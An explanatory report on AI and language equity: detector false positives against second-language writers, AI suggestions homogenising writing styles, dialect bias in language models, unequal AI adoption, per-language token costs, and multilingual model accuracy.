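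How often human writing is wrongly flagged as AI-generated depends heavily on the detector. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, used manuscripts that non-native speakers had sent to a professional editing company, where one of the three researchers works. On the manuscripts from 2018 to 2022, the false positive rates of 13 detectors ranged from 0% to 100%. Some detectors flagged more manuscripts after human editing (one went from 25% to 32%), and others flagged fewer (one went from 17% to 8%). The study has no native speakers for comparison, so it can't measure bias, but it shows that AI detectors vary too much to have a single error rate.

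Independent tests of commercial products have also found low error rates, though these rates are not specific to L2 writers. Jabarian and Imas (2025), in *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection*, suggest that institutions first decide how many false accusations they will tolerate and then choose a detector. Only Pangram could keep false positives to 0.5% without losing accuracy. An open-source alternative mislabelled up to 78% of human text, according to BFI's summary of the study (2025). The research organisation Epoch AI tested the versions of commercial detectors available in June 2026 on 495 passages written before ChatGPT. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of them and Originality.ai flagged 19 (3.8%), as The Decoder reports.

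A detector with a true false-positive rate of about 0.6% could still produce no false positives in 495 passages. The passages also came from bloggers, novelists and scientists, whose English is unlikely to resemble a first-year student's.

The table compares tests that report separate rates for the two language groups. The last two rows come from Pangram, which has an obvious interest in the results.

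| Detector | Texts | L2 writers wrongly flagged | Native speakers wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of seven, 2023 | TOEFL essays and American pupils' essays | 61.2% | 5.2% |
| Plagramme | The same essays | 23.1% | 0% |
| Plagramme | Essays in Czech by learners and native pupils | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| Turnitin | English texts of 300 words or more | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Pangram | The same English texts | 0.02% | 0.00% |

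Length probably explains some of the difference, since a short text gives a detector little to analyze. After the 2023 study, the plagiarism-software company Turnitin reported a significant language gap only in texts below its 300-word minimum, according to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026). According to Chicago Booth, all three commercial detectors that Jabarian and Imas tested were less accurate on passages under 50 words. Short answers in language courses are therefore particularly unsuitable for AI detection.

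The still widely quoted figure of 61% no longer applies to the leading commercial detectors. The risk to L2 students now depends mainly on which detector their university or lecturer uses, and on whether anyone has tested it on essays like theirs.

### How many of the accused are innocent

A false positive rate is the share of honest students whom a detector flags. A disciplinary panel needs a different number, the share of flagged students who are honest. In a hypothetical example, a university has 1,000 students, half of them native speakers and half second-language writers. In each group, 20% use AI against the rules, and the detector catches 80% of those who do. Its false positive rate is 1% for native speakers and 5% for second-language writers.

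| | Native speakers | L2 writers |
|---|---|---|
| Students who used AI | 100 | 100 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 80 |
| Honest students | 400 | 400 |
| Of these, flagged | 4 | 20 |
| All flagged students | 84 | 100 |
| Share of flagged students who are innocent | 4.8% | 20% |

One in five accused second-language writers is innocent, compared with about one in 21 accused native speakers. A panel that treats every flag as equally strong evidence will therefore punish far more innocent second-language students.

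The share of flagged students who are innocent also depends on how many students cheat. If only 5% of the L2 writers used AI, the detector would catch 20 of those who did and flag about 24 who didn't, so more than half of the flagged students would be innocent. If cheating were very common, most flagged students would be guilty, but an honest L2 student would still have the same 5% risk of being flagged.

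That risk applies to each essay. If the errors were independent, an honest second-language student who submitted five essays would have a 23% chance of at least one false flag, compared with 5% for a native speaker. But the errors won't be independent, because a student's style doesn't change much from one essay to the next. Fewer students would then be falsely accused, but the same ones would be accused repeatedly, and a second flag would seem to confirm the first.

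### Correcting the language and writing the essay

This section has so far treated using AI as breaking a rule, but students use it in different ways. Suppose Tuan works out his own argument, drafts the essay and asks a chatbot to fix the English, while a classmate has the chatbot write the whole essay. Many people would say only the classmate cheated. A detector could flag both essays, because it looks for traces of AI in the wording and both contain them.

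Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues (2026), in *Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity*, tested AI detectors on 642 abstracts of published papers. They had an LLM polish each abstract and separately write a new one from the article itself. Pangram and GPTZero flagged none of the original abstracts from 2013 to 2015, but Pangram flagged 64% of the polished versions from those years and GPTZero 38%. For polished abstracts from 2023 to 2025, the figures were 80% and 49%. Of the abstracts the LLM wrote from scratch, Pangram flagged about 97% and GPTZero about 85%.

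The experiment probably exaggerates the risk of using an LLM to correct grammar. The LLM was told to improve the prose and make it sound more human, not just to fix mistakes, and the texts were published abstracts, not student essays. But the problem also occurs in Arabic. *AI Text Detectors and the Misclassification of Slightly Polished Arabic Text* (2025) reports that Originality.ai's performance on human-written articles fell by 69% after GPT-4o lightly polished them.

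In these cases the detector is partly right, because an AI did choose some of the words. Whether the student did anything wrong depends on the rules, and many students are unsure of them. In a British survey of 1,055 students, only 38% of those eligible for means-tested funding and 28% of the others said the line between acceptable and unacceptable AI use was completely clear (Wonkhe's *Disadvantage is a predictor of AI use* (2026)).

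Whether students should be allowed to correct their grammar with a chatbot depends on what the assignment tests. In an English course, the chatbot would be doing part of the assessed work. In a history course, it mostly removes a disadvantage for students writing in a second language, and a lecturer who allows it can't then treat a detector's flag as evidence of misconduct.

### Suspicion without software

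Even with a detector switched off, people guess whether a text is AI-written. The admissions office that Isley and colleagues studied had banned AI help but did not screen essays with a detector. It had long required applicants to declare that they had received no prohibited writing or translation assistance. In the 2025 round, 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones still submitted at least one essay that was probably mostly AI-written.

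AI improved the essays, especially the grammar, style and clarity of those by international applicants. But applicants who used it were less likely to be admitted than similar applicants who did not. Each AI-written essay was associated with a 1.5-point lower chance of admission, or about 3.5 points for a typical user. Among applicants whose essays were equally good, the gap was about 6 points. Isley and colleagues adjusted for some 400 applicant characteristics, but the applicants may have differed in ways they could not observe.

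Isley and colleagues also asked five admissions officers to judge up to 100 essays each, half of them AI-written. The officers did better than chance, but according to GPTZero, people had written about a third of the essays that the officers thought were probably AI. The officers also gave lower marks to essays they suspected, even after the researchers adjusted for essay quality and whether AI had written the essay. Peer reviewers who distrust papers that sound like a chatbot may make the same mistake.

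It is less clear that human readers are biased against L2 writers. Stowe and colleagues asked three experts to tell school essays from AI text. The experts did no better than chance, but they were not significantly more likely to suspect English learners of using AI. A study with only three experts is too small to settle the question.

### The case for enforcement

Universities can't simply stop looking for AI use, because cheating harms honest students. If Tuan writes his own essay and earns 58 while a classmate submits one written by a chatbot and earns 68, the classmate gets the scholarship. L2 students who follow the rules may lose the most, since a chatbot would have improved their essays more than it would a native speaker's.

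Such cheating is becoming more common. Do (2026), in *AI detectors and the fairness gap*, cites a survey in which 12% of British undergraduates had put AI-generated text straight into assessed work, up from 3% in 2024. In the Wonkhe survey, 45% of students eligible for means-tested funding thought that not using AI put them at a disadvantage, as did 62% of those who were not eligible. A rule that nobody enforces encourages students who think this to cheat too, and the example of the pupils in the Chinese county shows how much less these students might learn.

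Detectors also deter some students. Students from lower-occupation backgrounds were nearly twice as likely as those from professional and managerial backgrounds to consider the risk of detection when deciding how to use AI.

But determined cheats can evade detection. Karr and colleagues put their AI-written abstracts through a "humanizer", a program that rewrites text to fool detectors, and Pangram and GPTZero then flagged fewer than 4% of them. (Karr and colleagues did not check whether the rewritten abstracts still made sense.) A student who openly uses AI to polish her own essay may therefore be more likely to be flagged than one who submits an AI-written essay that has been through a humanizer.

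### What universities have done

Vanderbilt University in Tennessee switched off Turnitin's detector in August 2023. Turnitin had put its false positive rate at about 1%, and Vanderbilt had submitted about 75,000 papers the year before, so up to 750 honest papers could have been wrongly flagged. According to Do, several other American universities also stepped back from automated detection at the time.

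Hao thinks such bans overreact to the 2023 study. He compares detectors to cars, which cause accidents but which we regulate rather than ban. He and Do, who runs an education technology company, still agree that a detector score alone should not decide a case. According to Do, universities should also publish the error rate they assume and consider it alongside their number of international students. Hao recommends that institutions set common rules rather than let each lecturer decide, and that they compare take-home essays with supervised writing.

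That seems better than either trusting detectors or banning them, provided a university tests its chosen product on old essays by its own L2 students. Essays from before November 2022 are ideal, because any flag on them is almost certainly false.

Other evidence in a case also needs care. Drafts, version histories and keystroke records can show how an essay developed, but a student who composes in Vietnamese and pastes in a translation will leave a record that looks much like cheating. A supervised essay will usually contain worse English than one written at home with a dictionary and plenty of time. If a panel asks a student to explain their argument aloud, it should give them time to prepare and, where possible, an interpreter, so that it tests whether they know the argument rather than how quickly they speak English.

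## Indian and American writers using the same AI suggestions

AI suggestions can change how people write even in emails and restaurant reviews, where few people run a detector and AI wording seldom leads to an accusation. Email programs, word processors and web browsers now offer to finish users' sentences, and a suggested phrase that sounds natural in Ohio may not be what someone in Pune would have written. Scientific abstracts have moved slightly closer to American English since chatbots arrived, but scientists already wrote to a common standard. *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) tested how suggestions affect people's writing about their own lives.

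### Four short texts

Agarwal and colleagues used Prolific to recruit 60 people in India and 58 in the United States, all of whom had lived in one country their whole lives. Each wrote four texts in English of at least 50 words. Three were about a favourite food, public figure, and festival or holiday, and the fourth was an email asking their boss for two weeks' leave. The first three topics let participants mention visible parts of a culture, while the email tested less visible ones, such as how to address a superior.

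Twenty-four Indians and 29 Americans were randomly assigned to write alone, and 36 Indians and 29 Americans to write with suggestions from GPT-4o, which was OpenAI's latest model at the time. When writers in the second group paused, up to ten words appeared in grey after the cursor, and they could press Tab to accept them or keep typing.

| | Indian writers | American writers |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per text without suggestions | 278 seconds | 232 seconds |
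| Average time per text with suggestions | 180 seconds | 161 seconds |
| Reduction in time | 35% | 30% |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 25% | 19% |
| Share of the final text that came from the AI | 53% | 42% |
| Texts in which the writer changed or deleted an accepted suggestion | 63.5% | 59.4% |

Indian writers relied on the AI suggestions more than American writers did. Both groups saved a good deal of time, and the difference between their savings could easily be due to chance.

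### Whether Indians did more correcting

Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the tool served Americans better, because Indians had to accept and correct more suggestions for a similar benefit. This is plausible, since the tool's first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for food and Christmas for festivals, and the first celebrity it suggested was never the one an Indian participant wrote about. But neither of the measurements behind the conclusion is convincing.

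One measure divides a person's writing speed by the number of suggestions they accepted. If Priya, in Pune, and Claire each write 60 words in three minutes, but Priya accepts six suggestions and Claire four, Claire's score is 50% higher even though they wrote at the same speed. The researchers left out texts with more than seven accepted suggestions, which reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. The measure also uses total speed rather than the speed gained, so it favours the Americans, who were faster to begin with.

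The other measurement, the share of texts with a changed suggestion, differed by four percentage points between the Indian and American writers. To test that gap, the researchers drew 100 random samples from the same texts and compared the two sets of results as if they were new data. With enough samples, almost any gap will appear statistically significant in such a test. Comparing the 144 Indian and 116 American texts directly gives a margin of error of about 12 points either way. The Indian writers had also accepted more suggestions, so they had more chances to change at least one.

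The experiment doesn't show whether the Indian writers put in more effort for the time they saved. Some may have accepted more suggestions because they wrote more slowly in English and found the help more useful. The researchers didn't test anyone's English, so they can't separate the effects of language ability from those of culture.

### Writing that became more alike

There is better evidence that the suggestions changed people's style. Agarwal and colleagues turned each text into an embedding, a list of numbers like those used in the study of scientific abstracts, and compared every Indian text with every American text on the same topic. Average similarity was 0.48 without suggestions and 0.54 with them, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations.

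The researchers also trained a simple program to predict a writer's country from the text. Its accuracy fell from 91% without suggestions to 84% with them. For the leave emails alone, which didn't mention festivals or dishes that could reveal the writer's country, it fell from 83% to 60%. Always guessing "Indian" would have been right 55% of the time, so the program could barely distinguish Indian from American writers in the assisted emails. Grammar correction doesn't seem to be the main reason for the drop, since the suggestions reduced errors by about the same amount in both groups.

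Two descriptions of Diwali illustrate the change. An Indian participant writing alone described worshipping the goddess Lakshmi with family, lighting earthen lamps and honouring cows. Another, using AI suggestions, wrote about sweets, gifts and "a time filled with happiness and warmth", which could also describe Christmas. The contrast is less clear than the researchers suggest. They say the assisted essays lacked details such as firecrackers, but this one mentions fireworks and oil lamps. The two texts are also by different people, who might have written differently anyway.

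Most participants still wrote about what they liked. Christmas was the favourite festival of 3 of the 24 Indians who wrote without suggestions and 5 of the 36 who wrote with them, nearly the same share. Sushi appeared in three assisted Indian essays and no unassisted ones, but that is too few essays to show that the tool changed anyone's choice.

It is less certain whether Indians moved towards American style or both groups moved towards the AI's. With AI suggestions, Indian texts were 0.22 standard deviations closer to unassisted American ones, and American texts were 0.12 closer to unassisted Indian ones. The researchers did not test whether those two figures differ. Indians also took more of their text from the AI, which would shift their writing further whatever the AI's style. The simplest explanation is that the AI moved both groups towards its own style, which was already closer to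 the Americans'.

The topics probably made the effect larger than it would be for an email about an invoice, which has less cultural content. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and chatbot users, unlike autocomplete users, can explain whom they are writing to and ask for a tone that suits an Indian manager. But naming a nationality may not change much. *Which India Survives Translation* (2026) describes a study in which GPT-4o mini wrote 11,800 stories for 236 nationalities. Nearly all had the same plot, in which someone reconnects with a small community by resolving a minor conflict.

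### Whole drafts in Japanese and English

A newer experiment, *AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (Sakai, Shoda and colleagues, 2026), tested complete drafts. In it, 86 Japanese and 89 American employees each wrote three emails to a boss in their own language. They wrote the first alone. For each of the other two, they had an AI draft they could edit. One draft was direct, and the other was indirect and apologetic. The drafts came from GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and the researchers picked those that differed most in style.

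Without AI, the Japanese writers' emails contained more apologies, polite requests and other markers of indirectness than the Americans' emails. With AI, both groups kept at least 87% of the draft on average. The direct draft changed the Japanese writers' use of these markers by 3.7 per 100 words, compared with 0.2 for the indirect draft. The Americans' use changed by 4.9 per 100 words with the indirect draft and 0.5 with the direct one.

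Sakai and colleagues conclude that culturally mismatched drafts are more disruptive. Such drafts do change writers' style more, but that doesn't mean people find them harder to resist. Anyone who keeps nine-tenths of a draft will end up close to its style, so the writers who start furthest from that style change the most. Japanese writers kept slightly less of the mismatched, direct draft than of the indirect one.

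The experiment shows that the effect isn't limited to Indians or former colonies, since Americans also adopted a foreign style when the tool offered it. In practice they will seldom have to, because the common models start from a style close to their own. But the models adapt to the language of the request. Drafts requested in Japanese contained 10.5 markers of indirectness per 100 words, compared with 7.8 for drafts requested in English. A Japanese employee is therefore most exposed to the mismatch when she writes in English.

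Telling writers about the AI's biases may help. Sakai and colleagues cite an experiment, *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026), in which a simple overview of those biases made writers rely on the AI less.

### How ChatGPT answered ten kinds of English

Many Indians, Nigerians and African Americans speak varieties of English with their own vocabulary and grammar. Most of these African Americans have no other first language, so a tool that treats such varieties as faulty American English puts some native speakers at a disadvantage too.

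For *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT* (2024), Fleisig, Smith and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 about 50 everyday messages in each of ten varieties of English, all written by native speakers. Two reviewers counted ten typical features of each variety in the messages and in the model's replies. Replies to Standard American messages contained 78% as many Standard American features as the messages did. The equivalent figure was 72% for British English, 16% for Indian English, 13% for Nigerian English and 3% for African American English. British spelling appeared in 59% of the Indian messages but about 9% of the replies to them.

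These percentages exaggerate the contrast, because many of the "American" features, such as the *-s* in "that helps", occur in almost any standard English text. A reply also doesn't have to copy the writer's dialect. For example, a British shop assistant does nothing wrong by answering a Jamaican customer in British English.

Native speakers of each variety rated the replies on five-point scales. Compared with replies to standard American and British English, replies to the other eight varieties scored 25% worse for demeaning content, 19% worse for stereotyping, 15% worse for condescension and 9% worse for understanding the message. African American English was an exception on stereotyping. People rated only replies to their own variety, so some of the gap could come from stricter raters. Raters also found the replies to the eight varieties more respectful on average.

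Asking the model to imitate the writer's style did not solve the problem. It made GPT-3.5's replies seem more stereotyped and show less understanding. GPT-4's imitations showed better understanding than GPT-3.5's, but raters found them even more stereotyped. One Nigerian was glad that ChatGPT was "almost thinking and responding like people like me", while an African American participant was "somewhat disturbed" by the idea of a chatbot reproducing the dialect.

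### Current models

Newer models still do worse with some varieties of English. *The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) tested eight models on about 1,200 problems in programming, logic, mathematics and planning, each written in both standard American English and African American English. When GPT-5.5 could reason step by step, it solved 91.1% of the standard versions and 88.0% of the African American English versions, which means it got about a third more wrong answers on the latter. All eight models did worse in African American English.

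Unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain this. In a further test on smaller models, African American English lowered accuracy by 3.1 points, while randomly changing or deleting characters lowered it by at most 1.2 points. The problems are somewhat artificial, though, since many speakers would switch to standard English for a logic puzzle. *Register Bias in Complexity-Based Large Language Model Routing* (2026) used short factual questions, which people are more likely to type as they speak. A leading model was significantly less accurate when the questions were in African American or Indian English.

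One likely cause is a lack of training examples. According to *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026), African American English makes up as little as 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training datasets. A model trained on so little of it will tend to continue a sentence in standard English, even when the user started it in African American English. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) gave six freely downloadable models the words "But I ain't doing no dishes" and a choice of two endings. Five preferred "I'm going to stay in my room" to "Imma stay in my room". A writing tool with that preference would correct users' dialect without being asked.

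Models also treat people differently depending on their dialect. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) found that earlier models assigned speakers of African American English to less prestigious jobs, even though the same models described African Americans positively when asked about them directly. Abdullah and Orji tested ten downloadable models for similar prejudice in *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (2026). They wrote the same 260 statements in four varieties and measured how likely each model was to describe the speaker as, for example, reliable or corrupt.

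When the models assessed possible tenants, negative words were about 20% more likely for Nigerian Pidgin than for standard American English. For standard Nigerian English, negative words were about 7% less likely than for standard American English, and positive words were more likely. Signs that the speaker was Nigerian can't alone explain the difference, because both varieties are Nigerian. Standard Nigerian English, unlike Pidgin, has the prestige of school and office. The favourable treatment of standard Nigerian English disappeared when the models assessed people as neighbours.

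The results warrant some caution. An AI wrote the Nigerian versions, although two Nigerians checked them. The effects were only modestly larger than those of trivial changes, such as changing a speaker's favourite colour. Abdullah and Orji also measured word probabilities, not decisions about real tenants.

Evidence on actual speakers of Indian English is harder to interpret. In *Invisible Filters* (2025), GPT-4o and Gemini Flash 1.5 rated anonymised job interviews from India lower for hireability than interviews from Britain. The two sets of interviews came from different people, so the British answers may have been better, or the models may have scored a British way of answering more highly.

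### A common standard and its price

One response is that a common standard is useful, and that cheap access to it helps people who lacked it. A reader in São Paulo can't be expected to know Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean usage. A tool that removes unfamiliar usage also lets newcomers compete now, without waiting for employers and reviewers to become more tolerant. The résumé trial on the freelance marketplace partly supports this, since clearer writing got more people hired. The reactions to GPT-4's imitations also suggest that many users wouldn't want a chatbot to answer in their dialect by default.

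The opposing view is that the standard happens to be one group's ordinary speech. Claire meets it without trying, while Priya has to give up writing habits that her own readers understand. If most assisted writing sounds American, unassisted Indian English will also stand out more, and people who can't or won't use the tool may be at a greater disadvantage than before.

Whether a suggestion helps depends on who will read the text. Indians commonly use "prepone" for moving a meeting to an earlier time. A tool that suggests "bring forward" instead prevents a misunderstanding in an email to Chicago, but in an email to Mumbai it replaces a word the reader knows with a longer phrase. Most of the Indian participants in the experiment presumably have Indian bosses, so their emails asking for leave were like the email to Mumbai. Yet the signs of the writer's country faded more in the leave emails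 than in the other texts.

The argument for a common standard also justifies only some of the changes these tools make. Standard spelling helps outsiders read about Diwali, but leaving out the goddess gives them less information. Deleting an apology that a Japanese manager expects doesn't correct an error either, and it may make the employee seem rude to the email's only intended reader.

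## Access, price and quality across countries and languages

Everyone in the experiments on AI suggestions had a computer, an internet connection and a model that wrote their language well. Many people lack at least one of these. Suppose Claire, Rakesh and Folake each want a chatbot to draft a letter asking their landlord to fix a leaking roof. Claire asks for it in English, Rakesh in Hindi and Folake in Yoruba. Tens of millions of people speak Yoruba, mostly in Nigeria, but it is a low-resource language, meaning little digital text exists for training AI. Folake may have more trouble than Claire reaching a chatbot, paying for it and getting a letter she can send.

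### Who uses AI

The broadest figures on AI use come from Microsoft, which estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in a given period. *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (Microsoft, 2026) reports a global share of 17.8% in early 2026. The share rose to 18.8% in the second quarter, with 33.0% in the United States and 64.3% in Singapore, according to IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026). The table compares richer countries (the Global North) with poorer ones (the Global South).

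| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap, percentage points | North divided by South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, which is true in percentage points, but the relative gap has hardly changed because use has grown at about the same rate in both groups. Microsoft bases its estimates on data from its products, adjusted for each country's mix of devices. These estimates are probably less reliable where people mostly go online by phone.

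Many people have no internet connection. About 90% of people in the North use the internet, compared with 66% in the South. Assuming that only internet users can use a chatbot, about 31% of internet users in the North and 23% in the South use one, so the gap narrows from about 12 percentage points among all people to about 7 among internet users. Microsoft's *AI Diffusion Report* estimates that nearly four billion people lack the basics needed to use AI, such as electricity and an internet connection. The pupils in Benin City could take part in their tutoring programme only because it gave them a computer lab.

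Income matters too. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, compared each country's use of Claude in 2025 with the use expected from its working-age population. Singapore used it 4.6 times as much as expected, India 0.27 times and Nigeria 0.2 times. Anthropic also found that a 1% higher GDP per head went with 0.7% higher use, so a country twice as rich would use Claude about 60% more per person. However, Strauss (2026) reanalysed the company's data in *Does GDP per Capita Really Predict AI Adoption?* and found that the pattern does not hold among middle-income countries, where much of the world lives, so something other than income must explain the differences between them.

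Language may explain part of the gap in AI use between countries. *AI Diffusion in Low Resource Language Countries* (Misra, Zamir and colleagues, 2025) tries to separate its effect from those of wealth and infrastructure, using Microsoft's estimates for 147 economies. In 2025, 9.9% of working-age people used AI in countries whose main language is low-resource, compared with 21.3% elsewhere. After adjusting for GDP per head, electricity, internet access and the age of the population, the researchers found a remaining gap of 2.1 percentage points, about a fifth of the level of use in the low-resource-language countries. Language would then account for less than a fifth of the original 11.4-point gap.

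That estimate is shaky. The plausible range for the shortfall runs from 4% to 38%, and the researchers could not quite rule out zero with two of the four statistical methods they tried. They did not adjust for schooling, so part of the apparent language effect may be due to a lack of education.

The estimate may also be too low. The researchers gave each country a single main language, and some of the resulting classifications look odd. Benin and Ivory Coast both have French as their official language, but the study counts Benin as high-resource and Ivory Coast as low-resource. It also counts Chad as high-resource, although many people there speak little French. Errors like these tend to hide a real difference between the groups.

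If people avoid AI tools because they work poorly in the local language, use should rise when the models improve. Microsoft thinks this has happened in Asia. In South Korea, the share of people using AI rose from 30.7% in the second half of 2025 to 40.6% in the second quarter of 2026, and Microsoft links the start of the surge to the release of GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. But new models improve in other ways too, and Microsoft's timeline of growth in Japan also marks the launch of a popular image generator. Microsoft also sells AI products, so it has an interest in crediting better models. Its evidence is consistent with the language explanation but does little to prove it.

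### What the letter costs

Companies that build tools on a language model usually pay by the token, a piece of text that can be a whole word, part of a word or even part of a character. Developers choose the tokens by running a program over a large collection of text. The program starts with single characters or bytes, merges the pair that most often occurs side by side into a new token, and repeats this many thousands of times. In the phrase "she shakes shoes", the first merge would join *s* and *h*. Since most of the text is in English, common English words end up as single tokens, while a word in Yoruba or Amharic may stay in several pieces.

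In 2023, Petrov and colleagues found that the same text could need up to 15 times as many tokens in one language as in another. Ahia and colleagues showed that commercial models cost more to use in languages that need more tokens, and that results in those languages were also worse.

Câmara (2026), in *Inherited Weights*, repeated the count with newer tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. He used 27 articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which say the same thing in all 31 languages he tested. The token premium is the number of tokens in a language's version divided by the number in the English version. With the tokenizer that OpenAI introduced in 2024 and still used for GPT-5, the premium is 1.53 for Hindi and 3.14 for Yoruba.

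Suppose the request for the landlord's letter takes 100 tokens in English and the letter itself takes 400. According to OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a million tokens cost $0.10 to read and $0.50 to write with GPT-6 Luna, the cheapest of its main models, and $10 and $50 with GPT-6 Astra, the most expensive. With Luna, the English letter costs

(100 × $0.10 + 400 × $0.50) / 1,000,000 = $0.00021

and a letter in another language costs that amount times the premium. The table gives prices for 1,000 letters. It assumes that GPT-6 uses the same tokenizer as GPT-5, and it leaves out any tokens the model uses to reason before it answers.

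| Language | Premium, OpenAI's 2023 tokenizer | Premium, 2024 tokenizer | 1,000 letters with Luna | 1,000 letters with Astra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.00 | 1.00 | $0.21 | $21 |
| Hindi | 5.41 | 1.53 | $0.32 | $32 |
| Hausa | 2.96 | 2.15 | $0.45 | $45 |
| Yoruba | 4.63 | 3.14 | $0.66 | $66 |
| Amharic | 9.99 | 6.76 | $1.42 | $142 |

The newer tokenizer removed 88% of the extra tokens that Hindi needed than English, but only about 40% of those for Yoruba and Hausa and 36% of those for Amharic. Hindi now costs nearly the same as English, while Yoruba still costs about three times as much.

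The Hindi figure is well supported. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (Churchill and Skiena, 2026) reports 1.59, based on token counts from a different set of sentences.

The Yoruba figure may be too high. Yoruba marks its tones with accents, and a computer can store an accented character either as one unit or as a plain character followed by a separate accent. The two-part form can take many more tokens. Vietnamese has the same problem, and Câmara found a premium of 3.56 for it, while Churchill and Skiena found 1.50 with the same tokenizer. Câmara's texts may have used the two-part form. He reports that Roy, Roy and Patel (2026), in *Measuring the Tokenization Premium*, found a premium of 2.37 for Yoruba using programming lessons. At that rate, 1,000 letters in Yoruba would cost $0.50 with Luna.

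These sums are tiny and still falling. In July 2026, OpenAI cut the price of an earlier Luna model by about 80%, to $0.20 and $1.20 per million tokens, according to Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026). Before the cut, 1,000 letters in English would have cost about $2.50. Even at the higher premium, a letter in Yoruba now costs roughly a quarter of what an English letter cost before the cut.

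The premium matters more for long texts and for companies with many customers. A model can only handle a limited number of tokens at once. Roy and colleagues calculate that 128,000 tokens of Bengali hold only as much text as 82,000 tokens of English. This makes no difference for a letter, but a student who wants help with a thesis in Bengali will reach the limit sooner than one writing in English.

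Somide (2026), in *The African Language Tax*, estimated the cost of running a customer-service assistant that answers a million questions a month, with 1,000 words of input and 1,000 words of output per question. At the prices he used for GPT-5, it would cost about $183,000 a year in English, $339,000 in Yoruba and $1.35 million in Amharic. These amounts are rough because he counted tokens per word, and languages differ in how many words they need to say the same thing. One long Zulu word can express what takes several words in English, so Zulu looks more expensive by his measure than by Câmara's.

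The choice of model can affect cost more than the language does. Somide estimates that the same Amharic assistant would cost $49,500 a year with Gemma 4, an openly available model from Google, because the model costs less per token and splits Amharic into far fewer tokens. That is about a quarter of the cost of the English assistant on GPT-5. The comparison does not account for how well each model writes Amharic.

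Tokenizers also differ a good deal for Hindi. In *The Invisible Language Tax*, Serval (2026) found premiums from 1.34 with Google's Gemma 3 to 4.56 with Alibaba's Qwen3. He warns against comparing providers by price per token, because Claude's tokenizer splits even English into about 60% more tokens than the others do.

Developers could reduce the premium further. Serval trained small tokenizers on different mixtures of English and French. Raising the share of French from nothing to a quarter cut the French premium from about 1.8 to 1.17. Going from a quarter to three-quarters saved only another 2.3% of French tokens and increased English tokens by 3.8%. A modest amount of text in a language may therefore provide most of the benefit, although a commercial tokenizer must cover far more than two languages with one vocabulary. Some of the difference also comes from the languages themselves.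 Arnett, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining and Mitigating Crosslingual Tokenizer Inequities*, trained about 7,000 single-language tokenizers. Even with equal amounts of training text, some languages needed more tokens than others. Choosing a suitable vocabulary size for each language narrowed the gap.

### Subscriptions and free plans

Folake will probably never be billed for tokens, because people who use a chatbot app pay a flat monthly fee or nothing, whatever language they write in. But a flat fee takes a larger share of a low income. If a plan costs $20 a month everywhere, a year's subscription equals 1.2% of GDP per head in a country where GDP per head is $20,000. Microsoft finds that the gap in AI use widens sharply below that level. In the Chinese county where pupils used AI for homework, the subscription would equal 4% of GDP per head. In a country with a GDP per head of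 $1,500, it would equal 16%, and most people there have less than the average to spend.

Exchange rates can make this worse. Somide notes that a dollar cost about 900 naira in January 2024 and 1,360 in June 2026, so a Nigerian who pays a fixed price in dollars now pays 51% more in naira. A subscriber also needs a card that works for foreign payments, and some governments restrict how much foreign currency people can buy.

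In *Do research AI rules disadvantage non-native English scientists?*, Adrian Wallwork, who teaches scientists to write in English, asks some of his former PhD students how they manage. A Kenyan researcher says that she and her colleagues mostly use the free versions of ChatGPT and Grammarly because they have no budget for the paid ones. An Iraqi who distrusts AI spends 17% of a month's salary to have a paper edited. American agencies charge almost $550 for a typical article, which would pay for more than two years of a $20-a-month subscription. These few answers don't show how common such problems are, but they suggest that even an expensive subscription may be cheap compared with the editing it replaces.

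Free plans help most people more than any discount would. The pupils in Benin City learned something even with a free chatbot. But companies often limit free use or offer only a smaller model, which reduces quality more for Folake than for Claire.

### How well the models work in each language

Anthropic's *Multilingual support* reports its current models' results on Global-MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects in 42 languages. Each figure is a model's score in one language as a percentage of its score in English. Of the three models in the table, Fable 5.2 is the strongest and Haiku 5.5 is the smallest.

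| Language | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.1% |
| Japanese | 99.5% | 98.4% | 97.4% |
| Hindi | 99.4% | 98.5% | 96.6% |
| Bengali | 99.2% | 97.2% | 95.4% |
| Swahili | 99.2% | 96.9% | 94.0% |
| Yoruba | 98.5% | 93.6% | 87.0% |

The language of a question now makes almost no difference to the accuracy of the best model, Fable, even in Yoruba, but it still affects the smallest, Haiku. If both models answered 90% of the questions correctly in English, Fable would get about 11 in 100 wrong in Yoruba and Haiku about 22. Rakesh would therefore lose little by choosing Haiku, but Folake would get about twice as many wrong answers with it as with Fable.

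Progress has been fast. Anthropic's *Multilingual support* put earlier Claude models' Yoruba scores at 53% to 80% of their English scores, though on a different translation of the questions. The gap was much wider a few years ago. On a translated test whose results OpenAI published in 2024, GPT-3.5 scored 80% in English, 27% in Yoruba and 6% in Amharic.

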